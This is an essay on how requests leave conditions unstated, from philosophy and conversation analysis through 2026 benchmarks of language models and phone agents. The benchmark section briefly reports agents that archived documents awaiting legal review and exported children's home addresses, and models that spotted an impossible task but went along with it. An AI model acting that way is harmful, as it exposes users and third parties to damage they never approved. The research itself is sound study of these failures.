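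McCarthy's defaults mostly help within a known context. Once the builder knows that the cage is for a bird, the default that birds fly implies that it needs a top. The default is less useful for noticing that the customer is furnishing a stage set and needs to reach in from above.

Wheeler thinks a machine can act appropriately within a context without representing the context. His example is Barbara Webb's robotic model of how a female cricket finds a mate. The eardrum nearer to a singing male vibrates more strongly, and she moves towards that side. The neurons connecting her ears to her movements are tuned to the rhythm of her own species' song, so other sounds don't produce the right movements. She therefore never has to work out whether a sound is relevant, so Dreyfus's regress cannot start.

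Such mechanisms might together handle any number of familiar contexts, but Wheeler admits this leaves new ones unexplained. To explain those, he suggests networks whose parts keep changing how the others work. In one type, called a GasNet, simulated chemicals spread through the network and alter how its artificial neurons respond. Researchers have used simulated evolution to design GasNets that control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler calls the evidence that such systems could explain open-ended adaptation "far from decisive". He agrees with much of Dreyfus's diagnosis, but argues that cognitive scientists have no reason to give up representations until somebody describes a mechanism that could replace them.

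Dreyfus replied that Wheeler had overlooked "background coping", a basic familiarity with the world on which all particular actions depend. Hammering has conditions of satisfaction, because the nail must go in, but background coping has none. Dreyfus is closer to Searle here than in his account of the tennis stroke, because he now accepts that the action itself has conditions of satisfaction.

### The burning building

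A request can also go wrong when nothing obstructs it and nobody misreads it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their elderly mother is trapped inside. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The outcome can come about in any way the laws of physics allow, but if it is too unlikely, the device breaks down first.

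The pump does not take instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user had also ruled out futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely, she would instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck.

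The user didn't have to list the obstacles to getting her out, because the pump tends to reset any future in which an obstacle keeps her inside. Nor can the pump misread the instruction, since it only measures distance. But the user left out the condition that she survive, and many others. Yudkowsky points out that it would be better if she were unhurt, and better still if nothing terrified her on the way out. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die in saving her, but not for a stranger to. He also asks about a convicted murderer who dies trying to save her, and about the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. Conditions like these resemble the ban on stealing another diner's steak, and neither McCarthy's boat nor Searle's cake illustrates them well. A default in favour of what normally happens wouldn't help, because people trapped in burning buildings often die.

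Yudkowsky observes that nobody has a ready-made rule in their head against blowing up a building with their mother in it. They judge it bad because they foresee that she would die and don't want that. A user who forbids the explosion and then the fall is recording such judgements one at a time, like someone who programs a machine to add by entering every sum separately. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" is safe only if the genie already shares the user's values, just as the rule "serve the meal in the normal way" works only for someone who already knows what is normal.

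How much of morality a wish must include surely depends on what the helper can do. The pump can bring about almost anything physically possible, so almost any human value may matter. A machine that could only raise a ladder to a window would need some safety rules, but it would not need to account for the value of Bach's music. Yudkowsky allows for this by treating genies that are not very powerful or intelligent as a separate class.

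In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once thought it would be very difficult to get superintelligent machines to understand or predict human values. He calls that view obviously false and says the essay doesn't argue for it. The essay is about the complexity of human values, which matters for what someone would have to get a superintelligent machine to want, regardless of what the machine can predict. Its central example isn't an AI.

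The essay supports him on this. It requires a safe genie to share the user's values, and a genie could predict every judgement a person would make without caring about any of them. But the pump also understands nothing, so the user has to put every value into its settings. If a machine already had an accurate model of what people would object to, a user might be able to refer to that model in a few words instead of writing the values out, though the values would be just as complex. The user would still have to get the machine to act on the model, and Yudkowsky's note is about that part of the problem.

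### Lists and finite specifications

Like the endless list of even numbers, the endless corrections to the wish might all follow from some finite specification, but they don't show that there is one. Yudkowsky measures the size of a specification by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the right results. Let f(x) be a person's verdict on a plan x, and let U be the machine that runs the program p:

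K_U(f) = min { length(p) : U(p, x) = f(x) for every plan x }

Every program is a finite string of symbols, so in principle all programs could go into one numbered sequence. There are too many ways of sorting infinitely many plans into good and bad to number them like this, so most of these ways have no program. Yudkowsky has good reason to think that human judgements do have one, because a brain is not infinitely complicated. If the judgements also depend on local practice, as they did for the waiter who moved abroad, the specification would have to describe other people as well, which would make it much longer but still finite.

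Searle's thesis is compatible with this. The formula includes the length of the program but not the machine that runs it, and a program does nothing without a machine. If people need non-representational capacities to apply any sentence, no list of sentences can by itself determine what counts as obeying an order. The Background thesis, if true, therefore rules out a complete list, but not a finite description of something that has the capacities. An engineer might use a full description of a waiter's nervous system to build a machine that served steak properly, but a trainee who read it would learn nothing about waiting at tables. The stored numbers of a trained neural network could be the same sort of description.

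Searle has a separate argument about whether such a machine would understand anything. *Intentionality and Background* (Negru, 2013) recounts his Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding and that intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about things, belongs only to biological organisms. Dreyfus instead thinks that what matters is a body skilfully involved with the world. Whichever of them is right, a machine that properly delivers the cake to the sister has completed the errand, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

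### Evidence that would tell the limits apart

Suppose a new delivery worker lets rain spoil a cake's icing. The mistake alone doesn't show whether he lacked a fact or a capacity, but what he does after the baker tells him that water ruins icing can help show which. If he covers the next cake, and also keeps one away from a lawn sprinkler on a dry day, he probably lacked only the fact. If he needs separate warnings about the sprinkler, a leaking gutter and wet hands, more sentences are unlikely to give him what he lacks.

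A different test would show whether a list can be long enough in practice. The bakery could write down every new kind of failure for ten years and count how many each thousand deliveries added. If the number fell almost to zero, the list would be good enough for the bakery's own deliveries, though a flood could still add to it. If new kinds kept turning up at the same rate, that would support McCarthy's worry about obstacles. Neither result would be much evidence for or against Searle's thesis, because someone has to apply even a complete list.

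One could test whether people must take part in a practice to acquire its Background by sending out a delivery worker who had only read about deliveries. If the worker failed at things the books explained clearly, that would suggest a lack of know-how. Success would count against the idea that people have to learn by doing, but not against Searle's definition of the Background, because Searle could say that reading had produced the necessary capacities and that these were still not representations. No number of deliveries could settle whether the capacities were representations. Introspection couldn't settle it either because, as McCarthy told the Dreyfus brothers, people can observe only part of what their brains do.

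## How people supply the conditions nobody states

People carry out requests every day without a complete list of conditions, and usually without wanting one. In a note to section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone saying, "Show the children a game." The hearer teaches them to gamble with dice, and the asker objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the asker must have thought of the dice game and ruled it out when giving the order. Many harmless children's games use dice, but in the German text the children throw them for money, so the asker presumably objects to the gambling.

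Hardly anyone who asks for children to be entertained thinks to rule out gambling. Yet an asker who objects to gambling afterwards doesn't seem to be adding a new condition. If the asker never thought of that condition, something else must have made it part of the request.

Perhaps the request ruled out gambling because the asker would have said no if the hearer had asked about it. Wittgenstein accepts that saying what you meant is partly saying what you would have answered at the time. But this test alone counts too much as a condition, because people's answers to imaginary questions also reveal their preferences. If asked about chess, the same person might have said it would be ideal, but that doesn't mean a hearer who taught the children snap got the request wrong.

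Wittgenstein gives his answer much later in the book, in a remark about arithmetic. A teacher who shows a pupil how to continue a series means the pupil to write a certain number at the hundredth place, even if the teacher has never thought about that place. We can say this because the teacher has mastered the technique and taught it in the usual way. Likewise, the asker knows how adults amuse other people's children and has used the ordinary words to request it. Among people who share this practice, teaching the children to gamble is a mistake, even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

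The comparison with arithmetic is limited, because the hundredth place has one right answer and "game" has blurred edges. If the children had played for dried beans, some askers would have objected, some wouldn't have, and many would have had no view until they saw it. Wittgenstein says that if somebody drew a sharp boundary around the word "game", he couldn't recognise it as the one he had always had in mind, because he hadn't had one. He also describes a man in pain who can hear a piano tuner at work, says "It'll stop soon", and later explains that he meant the piano. Wittgenstein thinks we can say both that the explanation reports a connection and that it creates one. An asker who objects to gambling for money is mostly reporting what the request was, whereas one who objects to the beans may be deciding on the spot what it was.

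A longer order is not always clearer. Wittgenstein imagines someone asking for a broom by saying "Bring me the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it!" The hearer would wonder why the person put it so oddly. Someone who said "Show the children a game, but don't teach them to gamble" would probably puzzle the hearer in a similar way.

### What Garfinkel's students could not finish writing

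In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes having his students try to write down what people leave unsaid. Each student took an ordinary conversation and used the left side of a sheet of paper for what the speakers had said and the right side for what they had understood they were talking about.

In one of these conversations, a husband tells his wife that Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter today without anyone picking him up. According to the right-hand column, Dana is their four-year-old son, the husband was bringing him home from nursery school, and until then somebody had always had to lift him to the slot. The wife asks whether the husband took Dana to the record store. According to the same column, she has worked out from the penny that they stopped somewhere together. She already knows that her husband went to the record store, and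 wants to know whether he went before or after collecting the boy. He answers that they went to the shoe repair shop.

The students filled in the left side quickly but found the right side much harder, and many asked how much Garfinkel wanted. He kept asking for more accuracy and clarity. When he finally told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible. As Garfinkel tells it, they could never have finished, because the writing itself kept producing further matters to explain.

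Garfinkel concluded that he had asked for the wrong thing. He had treated a common understanding as content that both speakers had and that a patient student could write out. He came to think that the couple shared a way of speaking and of hearing each other, which they used to understand each remark as it came. Schegloff, in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*, compares shared knowledge, in the view Garfinkel was rejecting, to two early computer memory drums with identical contents. Different people explain the same simple sentence differently, so someone has to reconcile their explanations, and then the reconciliations need reconciling too.

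That argument is weaker than it looks, because people who explain something differently may still have understood the same thing. Two people can describe the same route to the station in quite different words and both get there.

The fact that the students gave up is also only weak evidence that the unstated conditions can't be listed in principle. In this classroom assignment, the teacher could reject any answer as unclear, and no text could have satisfied a reader determined to keep doing so. The students might have given up after a few attempts whether the list was endless or only very long. They complained that there was always more to write, not that they had reached something they couldn't put into words, which fits Recanati's local expressibility quite well. The exercise does show that people can understand each other without first listing the conditions. The couple took only a few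 seconds to settle where Dana had been, though nobody could finish writing out how they did it.

### The et cetera clause

Garfinkel thought that every agreement, even a detailed contract, carries an unspoken "et cetera" clause. The parties know that things will happen that the terms don't mention. When one does, they reread the agreement in light of it and decide what they had "really" agreed to all along.

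Suppose a painter promises to finish the outside of a house by Friday, and it rains from Tuesday to Thursday. The contract doesn't mention rain, but the owner and the painter will probably agree that the promise allowed for weather, and each may sincerely feel that it always had. The agreement commits them to treating the written terms as incomplete and filling the gap reasonably when they reach it, even though it contains no unstated condition specifically about rain.

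The danger is that a clause like this lets people rewrite an agreement and call it interpretation. An asker who had secretly hoped for chess could complain that snap wasn't the sort of game they meant. But the hearer can answer that nobody would have taken the request to rule out snap, and others would agree. Because Wittgenstein appeals to the usual way of doing things, both people can argue from that as well as from the asker's word.

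Garfinkel was dissatisfied with Wittgenstein on this point. Burns (2025), in *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On*, quotes a recorded conversation, probably from 1963 or 1964, between Garfinkel and his younger colleague Harvey Sacks. Garfinkel says he can see what Wittgenstein means by a "language game", an activity that people carry on with words, but when he has to say what it is he can only repeat the phrase. He wanted to know how people apply a rule to a situation with complications that the rule doesn't mention. Sacks agreed that anyone can extend any description indefinitely, and he responded by studying recordings of real talk to look for the methods speakers use to manage anyway.

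### Understanding well enough

One way people supply unstated conditions is by checking that they understand each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and take each other to share, and "grounding" for the process of adding to it. When one person says something, both try to reach the belief that the listener has understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

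Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, follow this process through a recorded exchange in which one man asks another how much time Norman gets off. The second man says "pardon", so the first repeats the question, and the second says "oh" and answers that it is only Friday and Monday. Clark and Schaefer point out that his answer is also evidence of how he understood the question. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known at once that he had misunderstood, even though neither was deliberately checking the other's understanding.

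Clark and Brennan argue that such checking can end because some evidence of understanding isn't a separate message that the other person must acknowledge. If every "uh huh" needed its own acknowledgment, nobody would ever finish. But people also show understanding by giving a fitting answer or simply continuing to pay attention. For a request, the natural evidence is that the hearer starts doing the right thing.

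When the hearer starts doing the wrong thing, the asker can step in. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk in the way Sacks began, call this repair. According to Schegloff, nearly all repairs begin in one of three places: the turn that causes the trouble, the other person's next turn, or the first speaker's turn after that. "I didn't mean that sort of game" fits the third, except that the hearer has revealed the misunderstanding by acting rather than by speaking. Schegloff suggests that languages can have ambiguous words and loose grammar because speakers can repair misunderstandings. If so, it is a mistake to judge a request by whether its words exclude every misreading, because people have never relied on words alone for that.

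*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports an experiment on how much two people can leave unsaid once they have talked. It put 96 students into groups of three. One student in each group had 12 abstract black shapes in a certain order and had to get a partner behind a screen to put the same shapes in that order. They did this six times, with the shapes reordered each time. The first round took 340 seconds on average and the sixth took 49. In an earlier study by the same researchers, one pair needed 54 words to agree on a shape that looked like someone trying to climb stairs. By the sixth round they needed four, including "stair climber" and "okay".

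Then the third student replaced the partner. What this student had been doing during the first six rounds varied from group to group, and it made a large difference to how many words the director used for each shape:

| Where the new partner had been | Last round with the old partner | First round with the new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, silent, with the shapes in view | 8.8 | 15.4 |
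| In another room, watching the shapes and listening by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Behind the director, able to hear but not to see the shapes | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| In another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Hearing "stair climber" without knowing which shape it named didn't help. Students who watched by video had the same information as those who sat beside the director, but their first round took 128 seconds, compared with 70 for those beside the director. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark infer that people rely more on what they have established together in conversation than on what someone has only overheard. A director can't easily tell whether a person in another room is paying attention.

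The shapes had no names beforehand, so the experiment shows people building common ground about labels. It doesn't explain how they know what counts as a suitable game for children, and it depended on similar unstated knowledge. The instructions asked for speed and accuracy, and a partner would have achieved both by walking round the screen to look, but students know not to do that without being told.

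### A short request and a correction

Grounding and repair let people make requests without listing every condition. The asker makes a short request, the hearer acts on the most likely reading, and the asker corrects what goes wrong. The asker only has to state the conditions that a particular hearer has missed or seems about to miss.

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise their combined work rather than the work each does alone. Offering a rough description and letting the hearer help often takes less work than planning a perfect one, and sometimes the speaker knows too little about the hearer to plan a perfect one. One director described a shape as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the partner to say whether this was enough.

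Wittgenstein imagines someone who never goes through his front door without first checking that no abyss has opened behind it. The man might be right one day, but being able to imagine his doubt doesn't mean that we share it. In the same way, we can imagine most misreadings of a request without doubting what it means, so the asker doesn't have to exclude every one.

Correction works only if the asker finds out about the mistake and people can still put it right. A customer whose waiter took the steak from another diner's plate may never find out. Ten minutes of dice does the children little harm, but the user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump can't correct anything after the building has exploded. People therefore check earlier when an error would be harmful or hard to spot. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, someone taking down a book's identification number repeats "F six two" aloud and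 waits for a "yes".

The hearer also has to know how to apply a correction. Someone who responds to one by putting away the dice and teaching the children poker for money has missed the point. Wittgenstein says that when we explain a word by giving examples, we intend the learner to take them in a particular way. A correction is also an example, and a hearer can misread it just as Lieber's servant could misread the housekeeper's added instructions.

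### Practices that people only partly share

All this assumes that asker and hearer have similar habits, and often they don't. At Hanukkah many Jewish families teach their children dreidel, in which players spin a four-sided top to win coins or sweets from a common pot. Someone from such a family might well respond to "Show the children a game" by teaching them dreidel, and an asker who disapproved of all gambling might be upset, even though both of them know what "game" means.

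Trades and households differ in the same way. In an American timber yard, a "two-by-four" measures about one and a half inches by three and a half. An apprentice who cuts one to exactly two inches by four has followed the words but made a board that won't fit. A guest who offers to wash up may scour a cast-iron pan down to the bare metal because the host never thought to say not to.

Clark and Schaefer acknowledge that people in a conversation take different things for granted, "though usually not too drastically", but they give no figures. Schegloff describes work by Sacks in which the differences matter more. Adults decide who counts as a "teenager" and what everyone supposedly knows about teenagers, but young people decided for themselves who deserved to be called a "hotrodder". A film director who asked an assistant to find some hotrodders might therefore be a poor judge of whether the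 assistant had succeeded.

An account of shared practice should therefore allow that people get unstated conditions wrong. For a request to succeed, the asker and hearer don't need identical practices, only enough overlap for somebody to notice a mistake and for the hearer to understand the correction. The dreidel player and the disapproving asker disagree about coins, but neither thinks that showing children a game could mean locking them in a cupboard with a chessboard. Given Searle's distinction between a deep Background and local practices, we would expect people to share the former and disagree mostly about the latter.

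People also say more when they know they share less knowledge with the listener. The directors in the experiment went from about 8 words a shape to 30 when they met a complete newcomer. They didn't need the extra words for long. Across all four kinds of new partner, the average time per round fell from 153 seconds to 44 by the sixth round.

Mistakes are harder to catch when two people wrongly believe that they share a practice. An apprentice who assumes that a two-by-four measures two inches by four has no reason to ask its size, and the carpenter has no reason to explain. The apprentice's work looks right until the board is in the wall. A written list helps here. A timber yard can print a table of actual sizes because others have already made the mistake, so somebody knows which condition newcomers miss.

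Correction also depends on someone being entitled to correct. McCarthy's bird cage convention settles who should have spoken up, but only among people who follow it. A restaurant can usually insist on its own way of serving meat, and parents on their own view of gambling. If the asker and the dreidel player are two uncles minding the children for an afternoon, there may be no answer yet to whether the request covered dreidel, and they will have to agree on one.

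## Tests of language models on unstated conditions

In February 2026 a short question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask, "Should I walk or drive?" They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but many language models told them to walk. The question is a small example of the qualification problem, because the right answer depends on a precondition that the speaker doesn't mention. It led to several larger studies over the following months. None of them covers a model released after July 2026, so their scores don't show how newer models perform.

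### The car wash question

Wunderlich (2026) put the question to 53 models in February for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first attempt, 11 models correctly chose to drive and 42 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were.

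The wrong answers mostly said that 50 metres is a short walk and that driving would waste fuel. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's models Sonar and Sonar Pro recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Sonar made the same argument in all ten repeat runs but concluded that the person should walk.

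The company Rapidata gave the same question and the same two choices to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models beat that figure over their ten runs, and GPT-5 roughly matched it with seven right answers out of ten. The people had little reason to think hard, so the result shows how they answer a quick question online. Surely far fewer than 28.5% of drivers would actually walk to a car wash and leave behind the car they meant to wash.

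Some people thought the question was unfair. In a discussion on Hacker News (2026), a forum popular with programmers, one commenter noted that the question leaves open whether the car is already at the car wash. Another said it might be a toy car. A third Hacker News user, who got the answer to walk from GPT-5.2, suspected at first that the problem was not having specified where the car was.

The question doesn't say where the car is, just as the steak order doesn't rule out a steak encased in concrete. But someone who asks whether to drive normally has the car with them. If the dirty car were somewhere else and they meant to drive a second one, we would expect them to mention it, as we would expect McCarthy's customer to mention the penguin. The complaint also doesn't fit most of the wrong answers, which discussed fuel and exercise, not where the car was. It may fit an answer from Claude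 Opus 4.5, which advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, because that advice is sensible if the car is already there.

The question has become less useful as a test because so many people have written about it, and a model can repeat the right answer from what they wrote without working it out. In a later, undated run on the website of Opper, the company behind the 53-model test, one answer cited "rare correct AIs like Opus 4.6" in support of its choice.

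### How far distance outweighs the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to find out which part of the question produces the wrong answer. They used open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and compared the probabilities of the two answers directly:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. At a score of 2.2, for example, walking is about nine times as likely.

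The first version of the paper, from March 2026, measured how much the score moved when the words about the goal, washing the car, were replaced, and separately when the words about distance were replaced. In six models, changing the distance moved the score 9 to 38 times as much as changing the goal. This seemed to show that the models hardly took the goal into account.

In a July 2026 revision with new experiments, Li and colleagues no longer rely on that ratio. The figures of 9 to 38 came from changing the distance to 100 kilometres and the goal to buying a coffee. With vaguer wording, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio in the same six models ranged from 1.2 to 19. The two sets of replacements are hard to compare, because "not far" still suggests a short walk, while 100 kilometres is too far to walk for either a car wash or a coffee.

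A better experiment varied only the distance, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, in questions about getting to a car wash and, for comparison, a coffee shop. Whether to drive to the coffee shop should depend on the distance, but the right way to get to the car wash is to drive, however near it is. In all seven models tested, the scores for the two destinations followed much the same curve. The goal made some difference but didn't determine the answer. Qwen3-32B, for instance, first preferred driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

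One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference grew stronger with distance, as it would if the car were only a convenience. The model was generally less likely than the others to recommend walking, which it favoured only slightly even for a coffee shop ten metres away. Its answer to the original question alone would have suggested that it had taken the unstated condition into account.

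The researchers also wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts and gave each prompt to 14 models ten times. Most of the prompts combine a detail that makes one choice tempting, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated condition that rules that choice out. For example, a shop may not offer the service, or a person on foot may be unable to carry a sofa. In March the researchers counted a prompt as passed only if all ten answers were right, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 74.6% of them. In July they counted individual answers, and only on prompts where the unstated condition applied, and the same model scored 90.9%. In both versions, models did worst when some object had to be present, as at the car wash. On those prompts the 14 models averaged 61.5% under the July method, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of condition.

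### When the condition no longer applies

A model can answer the car wash question correctly just by favouring the more cautious choice. One way to check is to remove the condition, for example by asking about someone who is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card and so can leave the car at home. A model that recommends driving whenever a car wash comes up will get the original question right and this one wrong.

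In the March version, 12 of the 14 models did worse after the researchers removed the condition, by as much as 38.5 percentage points. But the rewritten prompts also differed from the originals in other ways. Their lengths differed by ten words on average, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met their later standard for a minimal edit.

For the July version they built a cleaner set of 100 pairs, called CORE-100. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which matters because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the better choice in both. They then put each prompt to ten models seven times. What they wanted to know was how much more often a model acted on the condition when it applied than when it didn't:

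selectivity = p(acts on the condition | it applies) − p(acts on the condition | it does not)

A model that always plays safe scores 100% on the first part and zero overall. The results for five of the models, all from July 2026, were as follows:

| | Acted on the condition when it applied | Acted on it when it did not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 points |
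| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 points |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but nearly a fifth of the time it also acted on one that didn't. It therefore ranks first on the original prompts alone but fourth on selectivity. The comparison with people somewhat overstates how well people did, because the same ratings were used to select the pairs in the test.

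By July, the strongest models rarely missed an everyday condition of this kind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the raters. Other models still had trouble with the original problem. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time when some object had to be present. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models recommended driving in only 46% of their answers.

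### Tasks that cannot work

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested models in July 2026 on tasks that are impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The prompts include quantities, prices or times that invite a calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and does not supply a plan that ignores it. The researchers call failure "salience bias", because the numbers draw attention away from the unstated condition.

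The benchmark has 1,145 items. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of them, and eight models passed fewer than 30%. Models failed more often on prompts with more distracting numbers. The models also failed in different ways. In 31.1% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the task without mentioning the problem. GLM-5.1 did so slightly less often, but in 44% of its answers it recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway.

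The percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses. While building it, they had a strong model attempt each item, and if it spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the item to hide the problem better.

### Sharing a pair of AirPods

Both the car wash question and the impossible tasks require an answer in words. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out a request by taking actions. Its 205 scenarios are based on things people do with an iPhone. A second language model simulates the phone, reporting the current settings when the agent checks them and changing them when the agent acts. The agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion on a list it can't see.

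In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one earbud and listen to a podcast. The phone is connected to the user's own AirPods. It plays stereo sound, with a different channel for each ear, and its balance is set to 0.85 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). If the agent connects the colleague's AirPods and changes nothing else, each person will hear only one channel, and the sound will be much louder in the right earbud.

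An agent that did well first listed the available devices, then paired and connected the colleague's AirPods. Next it looked up the audio settings, although the user hadn't mentioned them. It switched to mono, which sends the same sound to both earbuds, and centred the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent had to start it again. The criteria were that the right AirPods were connected and playing the podcast, mono was on, and the balance was between 0.45 and 0.55. In this type of scenario, 89% of the agents turned on mono but only 11% also centred the balance.

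GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models, passed 48.3% of all 205 scenarios. GPT-5 passed 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%. These scores are low because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a scenario. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario, so many of its failures came from missing one or two criteria.

The choice of scenarios also lowers the scores. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model clearly failed it and at least one passed it completely. This excluded every scenario that all the models passed, so a score of 48.3% doesn't mean that the model got more than half of everyday requests wrong.

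The researchers looked more closely at 156 attempts that met some criteria but not others, and found three patterns:

- Agents did not look around enough. Asked for captions during a lecture, most turned them on for the iPhone without checking where the sound was going. It was going to an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings.
- Agents turned on a feature but not the other settings it needed. In one scenario, a user at a theatre rehearsal wanted a flashing light for incoming calls. Agents turned on the flash but not the separate setting that lets it work while the phone is silent.
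- Agents did not put things back. A user wanted less movement on the screen during a video editing session, and the calendar showed that the session would last two hours. Agents changed the setting for the whole phone and made no plan to restore it afterwards.

The first and third patterns differ from the car wash mistake. A model can answer the car wash question using only the question itself and knowledge of what happens at a car wash. But an agent could not infer from general knowledge about phones that this lecture was playing through an Apple TV. It had to know that this was worth checking, as the waiter does when he looks in the fridge before promising a steak.

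Other failures involved harm that the user probably wouldn't have thought to forbid. When asked to archive old documents, 68% of agents didn't check whether any were still awaiting legal review. In another scenario, agents exporting a list of players for a youth sports tournament included the children's home addresses.

### When the agent may ask a question

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter didn't let agents ask the user questions, reasoning that many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. This prevents agents from clearing up misunderstandings the way people do in conversation, so the scores don't measure how well an agent and a user could do together.

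In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, a paper from early 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents descriptions of software problems with important details removed. Some agents had to work from the shortened description alone, while others could question a simulated user who had the full one. Asking questions helped considerably, but the models were poor at telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones.

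An agent may get good answers when it asks and still fail because it doesn't recognize when to ask. The agents in the AirPods scenario could look up the balance at any time, and being allowed to ask the user about it wouldn't have helped an agent that never thought about the balance. Asking about everything wouldn't solve the problem either, because the user would then have to list the conditions.

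Models can also respond to a correction. In an undated run that Opper published, several models discussed a car wash two feet away. GPT-5.5 at first overlooked that the car, and not just its owner, had to get there, but it changed its answer after Gemini 3.5 Flash made that argument. This is only one conversation, but it resembles how people correct misunderstandings, since a single remark was enough and nobody had to list any other conditions.

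### Lacking a condition or failing to apply it

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may lack information about what a car wash requires, or may have it and not use it. Wunderlich's repeated runs suggest the second explanation for at least some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly in four of ten runs. In one correct run, it gave the reason that the car had to be at the car wash, and in one wrong run, it wrote that the walk would take less than a minute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but recommended walking in the same answer.

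Hints seem to offer a way to test whether models know the unstated condition. In the March version of *The Model Says Walk*, a small hint about the condition raised accuracy by an average of 15.3 points. The paper concludes that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. However, the hints came with other changes to the wording. The most explicit version of the car wash prompt asks how to get the car to the car wash, which comes close to stating the answer.

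CORE-100 has a fairer version of this test. Its prompts add either a clause that states the condition, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover. Compared with the irrelevant clause, the relevant one raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points, mostly because they had little room to improve. The irrelevant clause alone made almost no difference, so the gains came from the content of the hint and not just from extra attention to the couch.

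That result alone can't show whether the models already had the knowledge, because a hint that states a condition also supplies it. Someone who didn't know that couches are heavy would benefit from being told. A better test is to ask about the condition separately, as Wu and colleagues did with four models, using cases in which the model had recognised the problem but complied anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models got it right more than 90% of the time. That isn't surprising, since they had already noticed the problem, and it doesn't show what they knew in the more troubling cases where they never mentioned it.

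Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked inside two open models for knowledge of the hidden condition. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to distinguish prompts in which the condition applied from prompts in which it didn't. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, but its readings were only weakly related to the models' answers.

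The researchers then copied internal numbers from a prompt that stated the condition into the same model as it processed a prompt that omitted it. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on average and had little effect on prompts where the condition didn't apply. Qwen3-14B therefore seems to have had the information in a form it could use. In GPT-OSS-20B, the change had almost no effect, so the results show only that a probe could find a difference, though changing the numbers at a single layer may have been too small an intervention.

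A probe may also detect something other than the condition, such as greater length or awkwardness in the prompts that lack it. The rewritten prompts in the March benchmark did differ in length. So the probe's high accuracy is suggestive, but the models' contradictory answers are simpler evidence that they can have a fact and fail to use it.

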